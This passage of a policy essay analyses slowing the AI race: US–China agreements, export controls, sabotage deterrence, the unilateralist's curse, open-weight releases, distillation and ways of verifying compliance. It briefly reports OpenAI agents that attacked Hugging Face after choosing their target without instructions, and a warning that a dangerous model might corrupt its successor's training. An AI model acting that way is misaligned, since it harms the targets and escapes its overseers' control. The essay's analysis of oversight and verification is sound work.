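This assumes that the rival can make progress without the leader. Suppose instead that it can only copy the leader's work and always reaches the leader's level three months late. When the leader halves its speed, the rival continues at full speed for three months because it is still copying work from before the slowdown. By the time it reaches the point where the leader slowed down, the leader is ahead by one and a half months of progress at the old speed. From then on, the rival moves at half speed too. The gap in capability has halved, but the rival is still three months behind and never catches up.

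Real rivals probably both copy the leader and make progress of their own. If half of a rival's speed depends on the leader's, and we ignore the delay in copying, the rival slows to three-quarters speed when the leader slows to half speed, and a three-month lead lasts a year. Copying also reduces the benefit of racing, because a rival that can copy everything within three months will stay three months behind however fast the leader goes.

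The three-month figure is realistic for public models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

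Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the estimate compares released models on a set of tests. It does not measure how many chips each country has, how widely its businesses use AI or what its military can do. It also leaves out unreleased models, so Anthropic's November pause on releases could shrink the estimated gap while the gap between the countries' best models, released or not, grows.

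The gap also depends on the task. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If the leader slowed to half speed, a lead of that size would last 12 to 14 months against an independent rival.

Nobody outside the Chinese AI companies knows how much they depend on distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. The Banks–Schiff bill treats distillation as a serious threat, but a lab that used it to catch up might be able to keep advancing on its own.

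### A ladder of agreements

Amodei's September essay called for coordination with authoritarian governments and proposed several levels of agreement, which ABC News describes in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users make them. A harder one would require countries to test models for cyber and biological dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

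The first level requires the least of each side because neither government gains when a terrorist builds a weapon. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports his statement and argues that the major powers increasingly worry about the same four things: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control.

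States with similar worries about AI don't always have similar interests. GCSP itself notes that hostile states have used frontier models to automate cyberattacks. A government that fears such attacks may also want to carry them out, so a ban on AI-enabled hacking would make it give up something it wants, while a ban on helping terrorists would not. The same is true of mass manipulation, which a government may both fear and want to use.

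The United States and China have more common ground on testing. According to GCSP, a Chinese standards framework has a special tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ operations, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress aimed for a comparable threshold. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release. In June Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Both countries could build on this work, though sharing test results with a rival is harder than agreeing to test.

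Amodei argues that a speed limit slowing the AI race from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while each side kept its deterrent. The comparison works well for the leader, because if both countries halve their speed, a three-month lead in capability stays the same size and the rival needs six months to cover it.

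An agreement to limit AI self-improvement works less well for the country that is behind, which would be agreeing to stay behind for longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their missile treaties after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Inspectors would also need methods other than the satellites that counted missile silos, because self-improvement happens inside a company's computers.

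The argument that slowing down helps China is strongest when the United States slows down first. Amodei says that the steps of his plan need not happen strictly in order and that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But if companies in democracies halve their speed and the talks with China fail, the United States would be in the same position as the leader in the first example above, whose independent rival catches up in six months.

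People who want to keep racing can also argue that a deal might bind the United States more tightly than China. American companies face journalists, courts and employees who resign in public, so their cheating would be hard to hide. They can add that the American lead makes China willing to negotiate, and that giving it up early would leave the United States with nothing to offer.

These are good reasons to limit how far the United States slows down alone, but they don't rule out a small slowdown. The table shows that a small slowdown uses up a lead gradually, so a government could try one while it negotiates and speed up again if the talks fail. But recursive self-improvement could make even a brief delay more damaging to that lead, because if progress is accelerating, three months' work soon produces a much larger difference in capability than it used to.

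Supporters of racing also have to explain what a lead would achieve. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins and can turn that lead into strategic gain. If the Capitol panellists were right that widespread use matters more than having the best model, a short delay in frontier development would set a country back less than that belief implies.

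### The September hotline

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The official Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), contained one sentence about AI and did not mention the proposal.

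Xi Jinping arrived in Washington three days later. According to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), he told Trump that their countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". He also said that AI should stay under human control. Trump stressed that it was important to keep talking.

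The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet alongside the statement from China's State Council, which is almost identical but calls the subject AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also listed the channel among the results of the visit in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

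Officials have compared such channels to the telephone and teleprinter links that nuclear powers set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July chose their target without instructions. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing could have mistaken the attack for an American government operation. A prompt warning through such a channel might have prevented retaliation, if Beijing had believed it.

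A channel helps only if both sides choose to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI warning would also be awkward to send because it could reveal a company's weaknesses or an unreleased capability. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

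The September visit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as a set of small steps without a major breakthrough. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the leaders' personal relationship.

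Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. This could cause confusion, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while many researchers reserve it for systems far beyond human ability.

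Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may also be weaker, because an officer who spends ten seconds approving a computer's list of targets would still count as involved. Bessent had expected the talks to cover methods for testing models before release, so the two governments have begun to discuss the middle of Amodei's ladder. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast it develops AI.

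### Export controls

The September proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc. The omission probably made it easier to agree on a hotline, but it also meant the proposal didn't address what each side most wants to change.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. One idea behind the controls is compute governance, or governing AI through the computing power it needs. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so a government can restrict them more easily than ideas.

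Chinese companies got around the limits by renting chips in overseas data centres. A new American rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented overseas chips entirely.

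If those sources are right, and each release still brings the same improvement, Moonshot's speed would halve. Export controls could therefore let a leading American developer halve its own speed without losing any of its lead. They would allow less of a slowdown if Moonshot used the longer intervals between releases to make bigger improvements, or if China replaced the missing chips with its own.

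States can also offer to relax chip controls as part of a deal. A lagging state may need compensation before it will accept a pause, and access to chips is an obvious form. But chips are awkward compensation for a slowdown because they help the recipient go faster. The supplier could release them in stages, or only to data centres it can inspect, and stop if the recipient breaks the agreement, although chips already delivered would be harder to take back.

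China has its own leverage. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by putting export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A year later the White House was still trying to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate, ABC News reported. In October 2026 China also proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. These would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

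Each set of controls gives the state that imposes it something to bargain with, but it also makes the other side more suspicious and encourages it to find substitutes. Those substitutes gradually make the threat less useful, so a government that wants to trade its controls for an agreement has to do so while they still limit the target.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another way to restrain a rival, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, rivals would respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" (quoted in Cass-Beggs and da Mota) with preventive sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres.

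The threat of sabotage works like the regulator's fine in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, except that a rival imposes it. In that game, both countries get 4 if they pace, while a country that races against a pacer gets 5. Suppose sabotage has a probability q of reducing the racer's payoff to zero. Racing against a pacer is then worth 5(1 − q). If q is above 20%, this is less than 4, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The calculation assumes that sabotage doesn't reduce the saboteur's own payoff or start a war.

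MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation where either superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before a rival has attacked anyone, based on a guess about what its next model will do.

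Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss a breakthrough that needed no new buildings, or wrongly conclude that a rival had made one. It would then sabotage a country that was keeping to its side of the bargain, and the victim would reasonably see this as aggression. Better security makes the problem worse, because a company that protects its models from foreign spies also makes it harder for the rival government to know that nothing alarming is going on.

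Sabotage, too, may only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. Destroying a data centre would be a bigger setback, but bombing one in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that MAIM can be fragile and still be better than an unrestrained race or a treaty that nobody can verify. Supporters also point out that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects, so rejecting the proposal would not remove the threat.

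The Canadian workshop recommended that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that hacking a training run would not lead directly to missile strikes. The Capitol panellists had said that a conflict could start if a state took destabilising actions to constrain a rival. Agreed limits might make sabotage less dangerous, but the two governments have not yet said publicly who will answer the hotline, and to set limits they would have to discuss in advance how they planned to attack each other's laboratories.

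## Developers outside an agreement

Even if the leading AI companies agreed to slow down and kept their word, a developer that had never signed could release a model as dangerous as the ones they were holding back. It might sincerely believe the model was safe, or it might know it wasn't and be happy to let others make the sacrifices that caution requires.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a problem that can arise even when everyone means well. If any one person can take a step alone,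 the person most optimistic about the results decides for everyone whether it is taken.

In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each agent estimates it with some random error. If the action is harmful, and each agent has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

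Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases the model, even though none of them is greedy.

This calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently, but real developers read the same research and use many of the same tests. If they all relied only on the same test, they would all be wrong 5% of the time and all be right the rest of the time. The middle column of the table below shows the results if half of each developer's 5% chance of error comes from a flaw in a shared test and half from its own mistakes.

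| Developers | Independent mistakes | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 55% | 5% |

Shared mistakes lower the risk here only because each developer's error rate stays at 5%. If a popular test fails to detect a danger and this raises each developer's error rate to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten developers releases the model is 89%, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent.

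Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. If the ten developers released the model only when at least six approved, independent mistakes would lead to a wrong release about three times in a million. In the half-shared case, the vote would lead to a wrong release 2.5% of the time, because all ten would be relying on the same flawed test.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Sharing data and reasoning might correct the optimist's mistake, although sometimes the information is itself dangerous. An agent can also correct for the curse privately by considering how likely it is to be right if everyone else has decided against acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate of the action's value above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54,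 and with four, above 1, which is as large as the typical error.

The remaining option is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, by law, by vote or by some other rule. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, because tall people aren't unusually optimistic. American microbiologists took this approach in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines the following year.

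Bostrom and colleagues see a difficulty in choosing who votes on whether to take a step. Some people can't take it because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among frontier developers would leave out the researchers who considered frontier AI too dangerous to build, so it would lean toward release.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, a point Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the disastrous ones. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential, in which case a push toward acting alone did some good. It is hard to argue that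 today's AI companies are too deferential.

### Free-riding

A free-rider benefits from the safety that other developers create by slowing down, without slowing down itself. Suppose a developer that slows down loses 3.5 and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of ten developers, including itself. If all ten slow down, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A developer that stays out while the other nine slow down gets 9. All ten would rather stay out, so none of them slows down and each gets 0.

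Better evidence about the danger can stop a mistaken optimist, but a free-rider may already believe the danger is real and will stop only if staying out of the agreement brings a greater loss. In this example, losing customers or chips worth more than 2.5 would be enough. The two problems can overlap, because a company that profits from a release will find it easier to believe the release is safe.

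Some cooperation can survive without any penalty. If only four developers slow down, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, which is better than nothing. None of the four wants to leave if it expects the other three to then abandon the agreement, because they would each lose 0.5 by staying in it. A fifth member would be tempted to leave because the original four would continue without it. The agreement therefore settles at four members, and the six outsiders each get 4 without slowing down.

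The example assumes that each careful developer adds some safety. If one careless developer can cause a disaster that hurts everyone, four careful ones add much less, and there is little safety for anyone to free-ride on.

### Releases that nobody can undo

An open-weight release is a natural case of the unilateralist's curse, because a single developer can make the decision and nobody can reverse it. A company that finds a hazard in a closed model can patch or withdraw the model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that OpenAI could not take back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them.

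Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set in an evaluation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, worked backwards from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

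In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the best open models it tested matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the leading companies agreed to put strong safeguards on a new hacking ability, defenders might have only a few months before a developer outside the agreement offered a similar ability without those safeguards.

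Developers often judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers, warns that individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer can truthfully say that it added little risk.

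### The case for openness

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies defended openness in a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They also argue that open models let universities and small companies build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and let defenders study the kind of AI that attackers use.

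Outside scrutiny is a real benefit, and AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because people who run a web server want its flaws repaired, while somebody using a model to attack others would rather keep the unrepaired copy.

Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban, but he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. AI might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, for instance, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would have to be global to work. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips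 that run open ones.

If the signatories are right about a particular model, the curse does not apply, because releasing the model benefits everyone and an agreement that prevented the release would do harm. Whether release is beneficial can differ from one model to the next, which is the idea behind the tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Developers would open models as far as they safely could and hold back the rest. But one developer with a lower standard could still release what the others had held back.

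### Latecomers and copyists

An agreement that covers every frontier developer today may not cover everyone who can build the same kind of model in two years. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

More efficient training is a problem for any agreement that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a limit set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. The members could keep lowering the limit, but they would then need to persuade many more developers to join. In the earlier table, the chance of a wrong release rises from 19% with four developers to 79% with 30.

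Outsiders can also catch up through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A developer can gain abilities this way without reproducing the original model's safeguards.

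Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up with US models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Not every outside developer distills rivals' models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

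### How many have to join?

An agreement may not need to include every developer, because few organisations can pay to train a frontier model. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, there are only four substantive providers of closed models. Many more companies release open models, but a company that gives away its best model has to find another way to pay for the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

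The chips are concentrated too. According to Just Security, a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 found that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. An agreement that bound every developer in those two countries would therefore cover about 88%. All other countries combined would have about a sixth as much capacity as the United States. They would also struggle to catch up quickly, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for making them.

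How much an incomplete agreement helps depends on the danger. If recursive self-improvement takes enormous numbers of chips, a handful of developers in two countries could slow it down without anyone else joining. But outsiders with far fewer chips will probably eventually build AI that can help someone make a dangerous virus, so for that danger an incomplete agreement only gives people time to prepare.

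Even at the frontier, success depends on more than chips. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on a leading index of model intelligence, and according to Interconnects, the company was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". This may be partly because Moonshot was using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which those companies can try to stop.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new defences had cut the data copyists collect by around 90 to 99%. According to 许 (Xu), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away paying copyists, and it acknowledged that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing. By December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* was reporting that many Chinese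 developers had moved to Google's models.

Stopping outsiders from copying their models is itself a coordination problem for the leading companies. Each company pays for its own defences, and one with weaker defences can undo much of the others' protection. Withholding a model altogether is more reliable, because outsiders then can't copy it by querying it.

Denying access could also persuade outsiders to join. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development. But threats may confirm some outsiders' suspicions about American motives. In September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times concluded in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the American executives calling for a slowdown wanted to maintain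 their market dominance.

A threat against outsiders is more credible as an invitation to join if joining ends the punishment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Countries that joined could trade with the other members, and poorer ones later got money to help them switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

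## Checking compliance and measuring the pace

A country can join an agreement and then break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. Western governments learned how big the programme was after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

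Without verification, developers have little assurance that the others are pacing, and nobody can penalise a cheat they haven't caught.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse developers who are complying. Suppose six developers are each inspected every three months, and each inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation. Over a year of 24 inspections, the chance of at least one false accusation is 71%. If the other developers respond to an accusation by racing, the agreement could end even though everybody was keeping it and the test was fairly accurate.

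### Why inspection is hard to accept

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. A government needs to see enough of its rival's weapons to know the rival is complying, but if it sees too much, it learns how to defeat those weapons. Sometimes no amount of inspection satisfies both sides, and they keep arming although both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem among the great powers between the world wars, between the Cold War superpowers, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

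Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspection mission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

The problem is worse for AI than for missiles in one respect, because an inspector who learns a better way to train models could pass it on to any developer with enough chips, whereas learning where a missile is hidden reveals something only about that missile. Inspections meant to slow the race could therefore speed it up.

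Several researchers have looked for ways to check compliance without revealing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to overseeing large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers conclude that states could eventually combine these approaches, but the technical ones need much more research.

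Combining approaches helps because a violator has to get past all of them. If three independent checks each catch 70% of violations, only 2.7% of violations escape all three. The benefit is smaller if the checks share a weakness, just as a vote among developers is less reliable if they all rely on the same flawed test.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and later announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and can use internal tools and systems with almost the same permissions as its own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including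 Hugging Face.

This is much more access than outside reviewers used to get. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR relied on internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer in that position can miss a problem by not knowing what to ask for, while a reviewer with a login can look without having to ask.

Embedded evaluators can also watch a model during development, so they might catch problems for which pre-release tests come too late, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a dangerous model might corrupt the training of its successor long before release. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use, which nobody can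 discover by testing the model alone. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in companies hiring them, but its argument doesn't depend on who is hired.

The arrangement produced its first big results on 5 November. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimated pace is close to the doubling that would trigger the strictest commitments in Anthropic's safety policy.

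METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers outside Anthropic can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and describe which of its findings depended on that material.

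How much the redactions matter depends on what the evaluators are checking. If companies agree on a clear limit, a rival mainly wants to know whether Anthropic has crossed it, and METR can answer yes or no without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. But the evidence on acceleration was ambiguous, and METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret it, so readers who see only the conclusion have to take a lot on trust.

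Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the state, which gives them a legal right to see a bank's records and can order the bank to change its practices. The bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, objecting that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but they don't cover friendships.

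Gyges wrote a month before METR's team started. METR has since contradicted Anthropic in print, which is some evidence of independence, but the objection about authority remains unanswered. Even legal authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it.

Another safeguard is for more than one evaluator to reach the same result. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can repeat a test, readers have less need to trust that friendships didn't bias the first team's findings.

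Employee-like access would be much harder to arrange between rival countries, because a spy would want roughly the same access. Governments would probably have to start with things that inspectors can count from further away.

### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could therefore try to use sales records, satellite photographs, electricity use and site visits to track who owns the chips and how much computation the chips could have done.

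Suppose a single training run is limited to 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, reaching the limit would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A country with 3,000 such chips would need more than two and a half years, so counting its chips could rule out a quick violation.

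Inspectors could check a chip's location without seeing what it is computing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server.

But computation is becoming a poor guide to a model's capability. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each. Many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The thresholds of around 10²⁶ in the Chinese standards framework and the American draft bill would therefore miss most of these Claude models.

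A lower compute limit covers more models but means more inspections. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ needs about 320. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban runs above 10²⁴ and monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Monitoring clusters that small would cover many universities and ordinary businesses, and their governments would have to agree to let inspectors in.

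A chip count also doesn't show whether a data centre is training a new model, running safety experiments or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures, since nobody could confirm them by counting chips.

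### Checking a declared training run

A developer could also declare each large training run and let inspectors verify the declaration. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and record the data and settings used in between. For each copy, the developer would give inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about its contents. Inspectors would later choose some intervals at random and repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each. If the records are accurate, the result should closely match the next saved copy.

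Inspectors can repeat a random sample of intervals instead of the whole run. If a developer has falsified 1% of the intervals, checking one at random has a 1% chance of finding a false one, and checking 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed related methods for checking which data went into a model in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

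These checks can confirm how much computation went into a declared run and what kind of training it was. They can't find a run that a developer never declared, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips the developer has and whether its declared work accounts for them. Small numerical differences build up during training, so repeating a run doesn't give exactly the same result. Inspectors have to allow for this, which gives a developer some room to cheat. They would also need to use the model and its data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, so rivals would have to agree on a secure place for the checks and on equipment they both trusted.

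### Insiders who report violations

Even a secret project needs staff. An employee can know about an undeclared data centre, a falsified test or an order to ignore a warning, and can explain what it was for. When Pasechnik defected, he told Western governments things about Soviet biological weapons that they had not learned from years of satellite photographs.

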